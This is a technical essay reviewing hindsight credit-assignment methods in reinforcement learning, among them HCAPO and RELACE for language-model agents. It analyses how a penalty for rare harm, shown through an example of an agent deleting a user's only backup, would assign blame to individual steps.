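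This would expose a fixed habit, but the trainer would need the harm probability of actions that the agent never takes. Li and colleagues get such information from a simulator that they can reset to an earlier state. A different baseline policy can change which steps a developer sees marked as dangerous, but it would not help the training update. Li and colleagues prove that their credits give the same average policy gradient whichever baseline they use. An agent that never tries an alternative still cannot learn from the penalty to prefer it, so something else, such as added randomness or an instruction, has to make the agent try it.

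### Adding up the ratios over an episode

Each ratio covers one choice. Combining the ratios into a total for the whole episode would be useful, because a developer could see how the risk grew from its starting level to certainty. Zhu and colleagues show that the logarithms of their ratios add up to such a total in environments where an action has only one possible result. In these environments, the harm probability after an action equals the harm probability at the next history. The two can be very different for agents with tools, because the reply to a command may itself raise or lower that probability.

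The remedy is to count each step as two moves. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat the randomness of an environment as the choices of an imaginary second agent, which they call nature. The agent picks an action and nature then picks the reply. Mukherjee and colleagues split the probability of a completed turn into the same two factors. Writing s′ for the history after the tool's reply, the change in risk over one step is

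ln [P(H|s′) / P(H|s)] = ln [P(H|s, a) / P(H|s)] + ln [P(H|s′) / P(H|s, a)]

The first term on the right is the logarithm of the hindsight ratio for the agent's choice, and the second is the corresponding quantity for the reply. Adding these terms over an episode cancels every intermediate probability. A harmful episode ends with a harm probability of 1, so the total is ln [1/P(H|s₀)], where s₀ is the history at the start.

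Suppose the harm probability at the start is 0.001. Any moves that the table omits leave it unchanged.

| Move | Made by | Harm probability afterwards | Increase in its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to clear files by name pattern and requests a listing | Agent | 0.004 | 1.39 |
| The listing breaks off after the first 1,000 files | Tool | 0.08 | 3.00 |
| Widens the pattern to a second folder | Agent | 0.10 | 0.22 |
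| Runs the delete | Agent | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| The only backup is gone | Tool | 1 | 0.36 |

The increases sum to ln 1000 = 6.91, apart from rounding. The agent's choices account for 3.56 and the tool's replies for 3.35, and the largest single increase comes from a reply. After the last row, the harm is certain whatever the agent does, so any later step has a ratio of 1, and the closing message in the original disk-space example would therefore get no blame.

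A method that scores whole turns does not separate the agent's choice from the reply that follows it. In practice, Mukherjee and colleagues score a turn by how much it changes the model's log-likelihood of the correct answer, and they note that this includes the information supplied by the tool. An equivalent score for harm would assign ln 80 = 4.38 to the first turn, more than three times the 1.39 due to the agent's choice. Li and colleagues object that earlier credit methods, including hindsight credit assignment, frequently fail to separate an agent's skill from luck. This objection applies to whole-turn scores. The exact ratio for the choice alone is not affected by luck in the immediate reply, because P(H|s, a) averages over all possible replies.

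Logarithms are not the only way to add up the blame. Pan and Schölkopf show that the return of an episode equals the average return at the start, plus the advantages of the agent's actions, plus the matching terms for nature. For the episode above this gives

−1 = −0.001 − 0.623 − 0.376

where 0.623 is the total increase in harm probability from the agent's choices and 0.376 the total from the replies. The two accounts divide the blame very differently among the agent's decisions. The initial decision to work by name pattern raised the harm probability by 0.003, which is 0.3 per cent of the total increase. In logarithms it accounts for 20 per cent, because it quadrupled the risk. A developer looking for the early decisions that set an accident in motion will learn more from the logarithms.

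Training with the policy gradient, though, requires the differences, and logarithms can give the wrong sign. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average log ratio under the policy is never above zero. In the three-action example, the average is −1.42 and the read-only check has a log ratio of −1.13. A trainer who used log ratios as blame would therefore give the check more blame than average and make it less likely. The correct update makes it more likely, because its advantage is positive.

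## Why were the classical estimators hard to use, and what was changed?

The 2019 experiments stored h in a table, which works only when the same few states recur. On larger problems, a neural network has to estimate h from limited data while the policy keeps changing. From 2021 on, several groups tried to make this work. They found that h was hard to learn and that the estimators conditioned on an unsuitable outcome, which would have been a problem even with a perfect h.

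### Learning h from limited data

In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vyacheslav Alipov and colleagues tried the state-conditioned form on Atari games. Their network for h takes an earlier and a later screen and predicts the action the agent took at the earlier one. A direct translation of the 2019 algorithm made almost no progress.

One cause was that h learned too slowly. Until h reflects what the outcome reveals about the action, the policy receives no useful credit, but harder training on the same few episodes makes the network overfit. The remedy builds the policy into h. By Bayes' rule, h is the policy multiplied by a factor that depends on the outcome, so the network only has to learn a correction g:

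h(a|s, y) = π(a|s) · exp g(a, s, y) / Σ_b π(b|s) · exp g(b, s, y)

At the start, g is close to 0, so h is close to π, the hindsight ratio is close to 1, and almost no action gets credit. When the policy changes, h changes too, without retraining. Alipov and colleagues call this a *policy prior*. In BeamRider, a shooting game, it improved the predictions early in training, when the policy depends on them most.

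### How a penalty can make the policy collapse

Negative returns caused a worse failure, and a safety penalty produces only negative returns. Suppose h has not yet learned to use the outcome and stays fixed for a while. With one adjustable score per action, an episode with return Z then changes the score of action a by

Z · (h(a|s) − π(a|s))

If Z is positive, this pulls the policy towards h and stops when the two are equal. If Z is negative, it pushes the policy away from h, and each update widens the gap until the policy always chooses the same action.

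In the three-action example, an untrained h might give each action a probability of 1/3. Suppose the policy chooses the wildcard delete 60 per cent of the time. A harmful episode then changes the score of the delete by −(0.33 − 0.60) = +0.27. The penalty therefore makes the delete more likely, even if the delete caused the harm.

Alipov and colleagues observed such collapses in experiments. In FrozenLake, an agent has to cross a small grid representing a frozen lake without falling into holes. When they added a penalty of −1 for falling in, the version with the policy prior learned to avoid the holes but never crossed the lake. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle, they added a penalty of −5 for dropping the ball. The versions with and without the prior both collapsed early in training, but the collapse was milder with the prior.

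Their solution was to add a learned prediction V of the return and to replace each reward with

Rₖ + γV(Sₖ₊₁) − V(Sₖ)

When V is accurate, these amounts average to zero, so the returns no longer stay negative. In FrozenLake, the agent then learned as well with the penalty as without it. The ordinary actor-critic is a special case of this method in which the action taken gets a credit of 1 and every other action gets 0.

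For a harm penalty, V is the negative of the harm probability. Without discounting, each step's new reward is therefore the decrease in the predicted harm probability, which is negative if the probability rises. The fix needs a harm critic to predict this probability, which weakens the case for using hindsight instead of a critic.

A further change capped h at three times the policy's own probability. This prevented a collapse in the ordinary version of Breakout and raised scores in some other games, but lowered them where the method already worked well. The cap would be a problem for rare dangerous actions, for which the ratio of h to the policy's probability should be large. In the three-action example, it would reduce h for the delete from 0.81 to 0.15, and the push against the delete after a harmful episode would shrink from −0.76 to −0.13.

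The full test covered 32 Atari games, with three runs of 50 million steps per game and method. Compared with the actor-critic, the hindsight method did better in 10 games, about as well in 8 and worse in 12. In the remaining two, Asteroids and Atlantis, the hindsight method never improved on random play. Rewards in Atlantis are very rare and arrive after long delays, so they are perhaps the most similar in these games to a penalty for rare harm.

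Alipov and colleagues also found that the network mostly gave credit to actions shortly before a reward and almost none to earlier ones. In the game StarGunner, an actor-critic that counted only the next five steps did as well as the hindsight method. In BeamRider, no fixed number of steps matched the hindsight method, so there the network had learned something more than a time limit. In Breakout and DemonAttack, the network made confident mistakes about which action the agent had taken. The researchers suspect that it attended to the position of the player's paddle or cannon, which reveals the action but has little to do with the reward.

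Schubert returned to small tasks to find out how much of the trouble came from errors in h. With a perfect h, the state-conditioned form significantly outperformed the actor-critic on all of them, including a simplified version of Pong in which some outcomes require a whole sequence of correct moves. With a learned h it struggled, mainly because h could not keep up with the changing policy. The policy prior helped h keep up, but extra training data from a different policy could make h worse. This is inconvenient for a safety penalty, because a developer would like to reuse harmful episodes from older versions of the agent, whose policies differ from the current one.

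### Unstable ratios

The weakness of the return-conditioned form is instead that its inverse ratio π/h can become very large. In *Hindsight-DICE*, Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023) combined this form with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and found that performance varied greatly between runs. Limiting the ratio to between 0 and 1 made training steadier but slow.

Their alternative, H-DICE, estimates the ratio without dividing one probability by another. It borrows a technique from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. Take two distributions p and q over the same items, and look for the function φ that minimises

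½ · E_q[φ²] − E_p[φ]

For each item x, this means minimising ½ q(x)φ(x)² − p(x)φ(x), which is smallest at φ(x) = p(x)/q(x). A network trained on this objective therefore approaches the ratio of the two distributions, even though training uses only averages over samples. H-DICE draws one set of actions from the policy and another from h. It also trains a model of the returns and multiplies that model's output by φ to obtain the inverse ratio.

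Velu and colleagues tested H-DICE on tasks in which the agent receives the sum of all its rewards only at the end of the episode. In one, an agent walks across a grid and gains 20 points for a diamond, loses 100 for stepping into fire and loses 1 for every move. H-DICE beat plain PPO and the two simpler hindsight versions on two such grids, a lunar landing task and two of four simulated robots, and did about as well as PPO on the other two robots. Each result is an average of three runs. When the rewards came immediately, PPO was much faster on the one robot tested.

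The paper reports the learned values for one position on the grid, where moving left leads into fire and moving right leads to a diamond. The credits in the table follow from the formula (1 − π/h) · Z.

| Move | Final return | π | Learned h | π/h by division | Credit | π/h from H-DICE | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −100 | 0.002 | 0.349 | 0.006 | −99 | 0.139 | −86 |
| Left | 69 | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.013 | +68 | 0.015 | +68 |
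| Right | −100 | 0.845 | 0.210 | 4.019 | +302 | 0.139 | −86 |
| Right | 69 | 0.845 | 0.434 | 1.949 | −65 | 0.014 | +68 |

Division gives a large reward to the move towards the diamond when the episode ends badly, and penalises the same move when it ends well. Errors in h probably cause much of this. The average of h over all returns must equal π, but the learned h for the move to the left is at least 16 per cent for both returns, while the move's probability under the policy is 0.2 per cent. Both estimates of h could be right only if the two returns together occurred in about 1 per cent of the episodes that pass through this position.

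H-DICE removes the extreme values, but at this position it also removes most of the credit assignment. After a bad episode, the step into the fire and the step away from it get the same blame. All four credits are between 86 and 99 per cent of the plain return, which is what REINFORCE would use. The experiments included no method that used plain returns, so it is hard to say how much of the gain over PPO came from hindsight. Retraining the extra models up to 50 times less often than the policy also hardly affected performance, which is consistent with hindsight contributing little. Velu and colleagues suggest instead that the larger amount of data per update made up for the data being older.

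In its main setting, H-DICE keeps the inverse ratio between 0 and 1, so the credit always has the same sign as the return. In a harmful episode, every step would get a penalty, including steps that lowered the risk. The paper acknowledges that this setting rules out "double-sided" updates, in which the credit can have the opposite sign to the return. A wider range allows them but made little difference to performance in the tests. Velu and colleagues also expect difficulties when returns are only 0 or 1, because h then has few different returns to learn from, and a penalty for harm likewise has only two possible returns.

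### Later states contain too much

Learning the ratio more accurately does not help if the exact ratio is uninformative. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug et al., 2023) shows that this happens to the state-conditioned form in many common environments. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the later state reveals every earlier action, so h is 1 for the action taken and 0 for all others. The all-actions update then becomes REINFORCE, with all its noise, just as it does when h is fitted to a single episode.

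The same effect appears in milder form whenever states contain more detail than the reward depends on. In one BeamRider episode that Alipov and colleagues examined, the agent hit a target, and the network gave credit to every action that kept the spaceship still three steps earlier. Those actions did not cause the hit, but they made the ship more likely to be exactly where it was when the target exploded, and the ship's position is part of the later state. Meulemans and colleagues call such credits *spurious contributions*.

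Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), replaces the later state with a *rewarding outcome*, which can be the reward itself or a description of the object that produced it. The gradient stays correct on average as long as the outcome contains everything needed to predict the reward. The paper proves that, in a simplified case with one decision and a reward only at the end, an outcome with less information about earlier actions never gives a noisier update. Conditioning on the reward alone gives the least noise, and REINFORCE gives the most.

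A finer description of the outcome adds noise because each episode ends in only one version of it. Suppose an agent can collect the same treasure from the treasure's left or right side. If the outcome includes the agent's position, the update after an episode that ends on the left makes ending on the left more likely and ending on the right less likely, although both are worth the same. These errors cancel over many episodes but are present in each update.

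In the main experiment, an agent in a corridor can pick up a key at the first step, then collects apples of varying value, and at the end opens a door to a treasure if it has the key. With 100 steps between key and door and exact ratios, COCOA learned almost at once to take the key, as quickly as a method with a perfect critic. The state-conditioned and return-conditioned forms did barely better than REINFORCE. Each state records whether the agent holds the key, so the state-conditioned form also credited picking up the key for every apple. The return-conditioned form had a systematic error even with an exact h. With learned models, COCOA also beat the method with a learned critic, because it did not have to predict the value of the apples.

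Conditioning on the reward alone cannot distinguish events that give the same reward. In another version of the corridor, the treasure gave the same reward as some of the apples, and COCOA learned noticeably less well. A variant that took its outcome from the internal features of a reward-predicting network could still tell treasure from apples and kept its performance.

Schubert had earlier reduced the information in the later state in a different way. He added irrelevant variables to his small tasks and gave the method a diagram of which variables affect which. A version of h that ignored the irrelevant variables always outperformed the original, and it beat the actor-critic on several tasks. This approach requires knowing the causal structure of the environment in advance.

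COCOA still had a source of noise because it uses hindsight only for later rewards and treats each action's immediate reward as REINFORCE does. Ramesh and colleagues apply the ratio to the immediate reward too. In a test with an exact h, very noisy rewards and a single decision between two equally likely actions, this reduced the variance of the update from 5.99 to 0.11. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, the two methods differ only in how they treat the last action, so the improvement would be small for a safety penalty alone.

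Their experiments also indicate when hindsight helps. In a game called Planned Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit, but the paddle freezes after a set number of steps, and irrelevant random rewards arrive until the end. With an early freeze and large random rewards, the actor-critic failed almost completely, while the new method learned the task. With smaller random rewards, the actor-critic did best at almost every freeze time. In the ordinary lunar landing task, where useful feedback comes quickly, all the hindsight methods did much worse than the actor-critic.

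A long delay alone therefore did not make hindsight the better choice. If a safety penalty is the only reward, no other rewards obscure it, and these results give little reason to expect hindsight to outperform a critic. The case for hindsight is stronger if the agent also earns rewards for its task. However, harm is much rarer than a dropped fruit, and none of these experiments tested rare events.

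### Separating luck from the decision

Mesnard and colleagues instead use hindsight to estimate how much of the return was due to luck, and subtract that part before judging the action. In their example, Alice plays football with strangers. She plays badly, but her team wins because of a strong teammate. Ordinary training would reinforce her mistakes. Because the teammate's skill did not depend on how Alice played, training can legitimately account for it afterwards, and the win is then weak evidence about her own play.

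The method gathers such information in a variable Φ and gives the action taken the credit

Z − V(s, Φ)

where V(s, Φ) is the average return given both the history and Φ. The condition is that, at a given history, Φ must be statistically independent of the action. If so, the baseline adds nothing to the gradient on average, and the squared credit is on average no larger than with an ordinary baseline. No ratio is needed, because h given Φ equals π.

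If Φ contains information about the action, the baseline absorbs part of the action's effect. In the extreme case, V(s, Φ) equals the return and every action gets zero credit. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because training proceeds as if chance determined everything. To prevent it, they train one network to summarise the episode in Φ and another to predict the action from Φ, and they penalise the first network whenever the second predicts the action better than the policy does. Φ is still never perfectly independent of the action. In a one-step task with almost no random noise in the reward, the method did worse because it attributed part of the action's effect to luck.

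They also tested it on a two-dimensional version of the key-and-door task, in which the apples in an episode were worth either 1 or 10 points each. The new method learned to fetch the key quickly and consistently. The actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80 per cent of the time, and both 2019 forms of hindsight credit assignment did worse than the new method. When the apples had a fixed value, the actor-critic and the new method both solved the task perfectly, but the two older forms struggled even to collect the apples. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned h caused this difficulty.

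The harm event cannot serve as Φ, because a dangerous action makes it more likely. In the disk-space example, Φ can be whether the user had a second copy of the files before the agent started. Suppose that one user in five has no second copy, and that the harm in the three-action example can occur only for these users. The harm probability before the decision is then 0.062 for them and 0 for the others, instead of 0.0124 for everyone. Using these probabilities in the baseline reduces the average squared credit by 5 per cent, from 0.0122 to 0.0116. The gain is small because harm is rare even among users without a second copy.

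### What to condition on for an agent

None of these experiments involved a language model or a penalty for rare harm. The argument below is an inference from their results, worked through with the three-action example.

The most obvious outcome for an agent is the transcript at some later step, since the history serves as the state. But a transcript normally contains every earlier action word for word, so the probability h of the action taken is 1. Its hindsight ratio is therefore 1/π regardless of its effect, and the all-actions update is exactly REINFORCE. For agents that drop or summarise old messages, h can fall below 1, but it then depends partly on what happens to remain in the history.

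The total return avoids this problem but mixes harm with everything else the trainer rewards. Suppose the agent earns +1 for freeing enough space and −1 for causing harm. An episode that frees the space by destroying the backup returns 0, the same as a harmless episode that fails. If all harmful episodes free the space and 40 per cent of harmless ones fail regardless of the agent's action, only 3 per cent of the episodes that return 0 are harmful, and the ratio for the delete action falls from 16.1 to 1.28.

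| Outcome | Ask the user | Read-only check | Wildcard delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later transcript (ratio of whichever action it contains) | 1.43 | 4 | 20 |
| Total return of 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Harm event | 0.16 | 0.32 | 16.1 |

The transcript makes even the question to the user appear to have contributed to the harm. A larger penalty would give harmful episodes returns that harmless episodes don't have, but only if the task reward takes few values. If the agent earned points for every gigabyte, almost every return would be unique, and h would have to be fitted to returns that each occurred only once.

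This leaves the harm event as the outcome. It fully determines the penalty and contains no other information, as Meulemans and colleagues require for a correct update with little noise. The trainer can treat the task reward as a separate outcome with its own h and add the two updates. If the penalty depends on the severity of the harm, a yes-or-no event doesn't determine it, so the outcome must include severity.

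Conditioning on the event discards information about what kind of harm occurred. Suppose an agent publishes a log file 10 per cent of the time, and publishing raises the chance of leaking a password from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent. The agent also has a 1 per cent chance of losing data elsewhere in the episode, whether or not it publishes the log, and the two harms never occur together. The ratio for publishing is then 9.2 if the outcome is a leak but only 1.8 if the outcome is harm of any kind. A developer who wants to know what led to the leak needs the first figure.

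For training, it is less clear whether to treat the two harms as a single event or as separate types. The expected update is the same either way if both harms carry the same penalty. With an exact h, the variance result favours a single event, at least in the simplified case where it holds. With a learned h, the corridor experiment suggests that separate types could be easier to learn, but each type would have fewer episodes to learn from.

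Any description of the harm should also be short and cover only the damage. "The only copy of the backup is gone" leaves open how the loss happened, so h is high for the delete only to the extent that deleting causes such losses. "The agent removed the backup with a wildcard delete" includes the action, which pushes h towards 1 and brings back the problem with the transcript.

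## Can a language model supply the hindsight probabilities itself?

The classical methods trained an extra network to estimate h, and many of their problems came from errors in that network. A language model can already assign a probability to any action after any text. A trainer could therefore add the outcome to the prompt and read off the new probability of the action the agent took. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called HCAPO, which they describe as the first to bring hindsight credit assignment to language-model agents.

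### How HCAPO scores a step

For each task, the trainer runs eight episodes and computes the ordinary GRPO advantage. It then scores every recorded action as follows:

1. Add the successful final state to the prompt that the agent saw when it chose the action.
2. Run the model once over the recorded action, without generating new text, and note the probability of each token.
3. Average the logarithms of these probabilities, divide by a temperature of 5 and take the exponential. The result is the action's hindsight score.
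4. Divide the score by the mean score of all actions in the episode, and limit the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. This number, ρ, stands in for the hindsight ratio.
5. Multiply ρ by the return, discounted by a factor of 0.95 for every step that remained in the episode.
6. Standardise the result within the group, as GRPO does with rewards. If the episode succeeded and the value is negative, set it to 0.
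7. Add it to the GRPO advantage.

Without the rule about negative values, the advantage of step t in an episode of T steps with return R is

Aₜ = A_GRPO + ω · (ρₜ · 0.95^(T−t) · R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ω, normally 1, is the weight of the hindsight term. The paper describes μ in two ways, as a mean over the same time step and as a mean over all steps in the group.

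Scoring takes only 8.3 per cent of the training time, because the model reads existing text and does not have to write any.

The main tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps, and WebShop, a simulated online shop with up to 15. Each episode received a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO had an average success rate over three runs of 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld and 73.8 per cent on WebShop, compared with 77.6 and 66.1 per cent for GRPO. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which compares actions taken in identical situations, reached 90.8 and 72.8 per cent. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the spread between runs, which was 2.3 points for HCAPO on ALFWorld and 2.8 on WebShop. On question answering with a search engine, HCAPO averaged 48.3 per cent and GiGPO 47.2.

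Tan and colleagues also varied the weight ω on ALFWorld, using the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Weight of the hindsight term | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 72.8 |
| 0.2 | 79.7 |
| 0.5 | 84.4 |
| 1.0 | 87.0 |

The steady rise shows that the added term helps, but it does not show that the hindsight scores are responsible. Even if ρ were 1 for every step, the term would still contain the discounted return, which favours short successful episodes. The first action receives 77 per cent of the reward in a six-step success and 57 per cent in a twelve-step one. This discounting alone could explain part of the gain, and it could explain why HCAPO's WebShop episodes shrank to about 5.8 steps while GRPO's stayed near 7.8. A run with ρ fixed at 1 would separate the two effects, but the paper does not report one.

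In a cleaning task, the model readily scored the final cleaning action as useful but sometimes gave too low a score to the steps that made it possible, such as walking to a place or opening a container. Tan and colleagues therefore added optional smoothing, which averages each action's weighted return with the next action's. On ALFWorld, this raised the 7B model's result from 91.4 to 96.9 per cent, but the 1.5B model's only from 87.0 to 87.2.

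The low scores for preparatory steps are a bad sign for safety penalties, because the early assumption in the disk-space example is a preparatory step. Smoothing would not help much, since it passes credit back by one step and 32 steps separate the assumption from the deletion.

### Why the score is not the hindsight ratio

The hindsight ratio divides by the action's probability under the policy, but HCAPO divides by the episode's average score. Tan and colleagues justify this by noting that the policy's probability for an action equals its hindsight probability averaged over all possible outcomes. That is true, but they average over different actions at different histories, all with the same outcome.

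As a result, HCAPO rewards actions for being predictable. The next table shows a harmful episode and assumes that the prompt gives the exact h. For simplicity, the episode has only two steps, each a single token. One is a listing, a routine command that has no effect on harm, and the other is the delete from the three-action example.

| Action | π | h, given harm | True hindsight ratio | HCAPO's ρ |
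|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine listing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| Wildcard delete | 0.05 | 0.81 | 16.1 | 0.98 |

If harm carried a penalty, the listing would get slightly more blame than the delete.

Averaging over tokens weakens the signal further. Suppose the delete command has 20 tokens and knowing about the harm makes the whole command 16.1 times as likely. The average token then becomes only 16.1^(1/20) = 1.15 times as likely. Tan and colleagues also divide the logarithm by a temperature of 5, which flattens the scores, although they call it a "sharpening" temperature. This reduces the factor to 1.03 before any clipping.

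### HCAPO with a harm penalty

Tan and colleagues tested only rewards for success. In a failed episode the return is 0, so the hindsight term, which multiplies the return by ρ, is 0 for every step, whether that step was a fatal mistake or a sensible action. All the reported gains therefore come from distinguishing between steps within successful episodes.

A harmful episode with a return of −1 would avoid this if the prompt described the harm. But if the agent also earned +1 for freeing the disk space, freeing it by destroying the backup would give a return of 0, and the episode's steps would again all look the same.

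Clipping ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2 also means that no step can get more than 1.5 times the weight of another. The GRPO term narrows the relative difference further. Suppose that, in the earlier group of eight episodes with one harmful one, there is no discounting and most steps have a ρ close to 1. A step of the harmful episode with ρ = 1.2 then gets −3.25 from the hindsight term and −2.65 from GRPO, or −5.90 in total. A step with ρ = 0.8 gets −4.69 in total. The most suspicious step therefore gets only 26 per cent more blame than the least suspicious one, and a step that lowered the risk still gets a large penalty.

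Discounting reduces the penalties on early causes. With a factor of 0.95, an action 50 steps before the end keeps 8 per cent of the weight. In the 40-step disk-space episode, the assumption at step 6 keeps 17 per cent, so its penalty can be at most 1.2 × 0.17 = 0.21 before standardisation. The closing message at step 40 is not discounted and gets at least 0.8, so a summary written after the accident would receive nearly four times as much blame as the assumption that led to it. A developer could remove this problem by setting the discount factor to 1.

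The rule about negative values would also have to change, because it protects every action in a successful episode from a negative hindsight correction. If "success" means that the agent freed enough space, the protected actions would include deleting the backup. A developer would have to apply the rule only to harmless episodes.

### Dividing by the original probability

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) corrects the divisor. It scores each recorded action twice, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that contains the final observation. It then divides the second score by the first, divides that ratio by its average over the episode, and clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. For the two steps in the table above, this gives 0.8 for the listing and 1.2 for the delete, which is the right order.

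RELACE still averages over tokens, but with a temperature of 1. A 20-token command that becomes 16.1 times as likely therefore gets a raw ratio of 1.15. The method multiplies the discounted return by ρ, smooths it as HCAPO does, and compares the result only with the results for actions taken in nearly identical situations. It adds this local comparison to the GRPO advantage and also sets negative corrections in successful episodes to 0.

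The following table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. Tan and colleagues copied their figures for GRPO and GiGPO from the GiGPO paper. Chakrabarti and Indurthi copied theirs from the paper on GraphGPO, a method that joins episodes into a graph of visited states.

| Method | ALFWorld, older baselines (%) | WebShop, older baselines (%) | ALFWorld, newer baselines (%) | WebShop, newer baselines (%) |
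|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 94.3 | 78.4 |
| HCAPO, without smoothing | 91.4 | 73.8 | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO | – | – | 95.3 | 80.3 |
| RELACE | – | – | 97.7 | 82.3 |

HCAPO has no advantage over the newer GRPO runs on WebShop. The same is true for the 1.5B model, where HCAPO reached 68.5 per cent and the newer GRPO runs reached 71.4. The training setups may differ, so this does not show that HCAPO is worse than GRPO, but differences between implementations are evidently as large as the gain HCAPO reported on WebShop. RELACE has the highest averages in the table. It leads GraphGPO by about 2 points on each benchmark, and its spread between runs is 0.8 points on ALFWorld and 1.8 on WebShop.

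Chakrabarti and Indurthi also tested parts of their method on WebShop with the 1.5B model. Weighting returns by the hindsight score alone gave a success rate of 75.8 per cent, and the full method, which uses the ratio, gave 79.4. This supports dividing by the original probability, although the full method varied by 2.7 points between runs and the paper doesn't report how much the simpler version varied. When they applied the ratio to an action's own return but not to the returns it was compared with, success peaked at only 60.9 per cent.

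The comparison with GiGPO, at 73.8 per cent, is harder to interpret because RELACE uses a discount factor of 0.6 and GiGPO uses 0.95. With a factor of 0.6, one extra step cuts the return by 40 per cent, whereas moving ρ from 1.2 to 0.8 cuts it by only a third. Episode length can therefore outweigh the hindsight ratio. With a harm penalty, an action would receive a smaller penalty if the episode continued longer after it, so training could favour actions that only delay the end.

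RELACE and HCAPO also depart from the theory by applying the ratio h/π only to the action taken, which counts that action's effect twice. Harutyunyan and colleagues multiply rewards by h/π over all episodes from a history, whatever action the agent took there. In the earlier success example, listing the folders has a true value of 0.9 and a ratio of 1.8. Over episodes that begin with the listing, the weighted return averages 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62, although no episode returns more than 1. Emptying caches gets 0.32 instead of 0.4. The estimates rank the two actions correctly but exaggerate the gap between them, and clipping happens to limit the error. Chakrabarti and Indurthi acknowledge that the original theorem does not make their estimator unbiased, and they describe their weights as measures of "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

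### Does the prompt produce a hindsight probability?

Even with the right divisor, these methods work only if the probability the model gives an action, once the outcome is added to the prompt, matches how often the agent takes that action in episodes with that outcome.

*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives this relation for single tokens from Bayes' rule. The relation holds when all the probabilities come from one consistent distribution over texts and outcomes. A model's probabilities are not guaranteed to meet this condition when a trainer inserts a sentence into its prompt. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026), which scores actions by how well they predict the task, states a similar consistency assumption and calls it "an idealization". *AgentOPSD* (2026) treats the action probabilities of successful episodes as unavailable. It compares the model's probabilities with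 and without a description of a skill associated with success, and presents the difference as a proxy.

Some indirect evidence also goes against the assumption. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) cites findings that pretrained models often fail at tasks that require reasoning under uncertainty, such as inferring a user's preferences. It adds that a model trained to act like a Bayesian decision maker may not compute its choices in a Bayesian way.

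Measurements from RELACE's training are more direct. Over the first 50 training steps on WebShop, the recorded actions had an average score of about 0.92, apparently under the original prompt, but only 0.28 under the hindsight prompt. Averaged over many episodes, knowing what happened can't make the actions taken harder to predict, so a true hindsight distribution should raise their average log-probability or leave it unchanged. Such a large drop in score is hard to reconcile with the hindsight prompt producing a true hindsight distribution.

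The wording of the prompt probably explains much of it. RELACE replaces the user's task with an instruction to reach the observation that ended the episode, rather than telling the model that the episode ended that way. On WebShop, the original request for a grey shirt under 30 dollars disappears from the task description, so a search query that repeats its details becomes less likely. The hindsight score rose to 0.79 by the end of training but remained below the other score, which was still about 0.92. Tan and colleagues print the prompts their agents used but not the hindsight prompt. They concede that adding the outcome gives the model inputs unlike those it normally sees.

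When the outcome is a success, it may not matter much whether the model treats it as a fact and infers what it probably did, or treats it as a goal and plans how to reach it. Useful actions should become more likely either way. When the outcome is harmful, the possible reactions differ a great deal. In the three-action example, the prompt could include the sentence "This episode ended with the loss of the user's only backup."

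- If the model infers what it probably did, the probability of the wildcard delete rises from 0.05 to 0.81, and its hindsight ratio is 16.1.
- If the model takes the sentence as a warning, it becomes more careful. Suppose the delete falls to 0.01, the read-only check falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and asking the user rises from 0.70 to 0.90. The ratio for the delete is then 0.2 and the ratio for asking is 1.29, so the penalty falls mainly on the safest action.
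- If the trainer copies RELACE and makes the loss of the backup the agent's task, a model with safety training may refuse. A model that complies has no reason to make an honest mistake, so the unchecked assumption at step 6 could look irrelevant.

None of the papers discussed here measured how a model's action probabilities change when the prompt reports harm. The results on ALFWorld and WebShop cannot settle the question, because they concern success and come from small models, which may react to warnings differently from the larger models that companies deploy.

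A developer could first check that an action's hindsight probabilities, averaged over harmful and harmless outcomes according to how often each occurs, equal the policy's probability of that action. In the example, harm follows in 1.24 per cent of episodes, so a prompt that reports a harmless ending should give the delete a probability of 0.0405. The average is then 0.0124 × 0.81 + 0.9876 × 0.0405 = 0.05, which matches the policy. If the two prompts gave 0.01 and 0.02, the scores couldn't be hindsight probabilities, because their average would be below 0.05. Scores that pass could still be wrong, since errors in the harm prompt have little effect on the average. To detect those errors, the developer would need to compare the scores with the actions taken in actual harmful episodes.

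### Using the model's reaction to feedback

A warned model's caution would ruin a hindsight ratio, but it can be useful in its own right. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), first presented at NeurIPS 2025, a second language model called the reflector reads what happened after a given step and writes advice for that step. The trainer puts the advice into the agent's prompt and measures how the probability of each action changes. Apart from a constant that is the same for all actions at the step, the estimated advantage is proportional to

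log [ π(a|s, advice) / π(a|s) ]

If advice about the lost backup lowers the probability of the delete from 0.05 to 0.01, the logarithm of the ratio is negative, which is the right sign for a dangerous action. A hindsight ratio above 1 means the action probably contributed to harm, but here a ratio above 1 means the action is recommended. A developer who confuses the two ratios will train the agent in the wrong direction.

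The paper proves that for any two policies there is some reward function for which this log ratio is proportional to the advantage. That function may differ from the reward the trainer cares about, so the method's accuracy depends on the quality of the advice.

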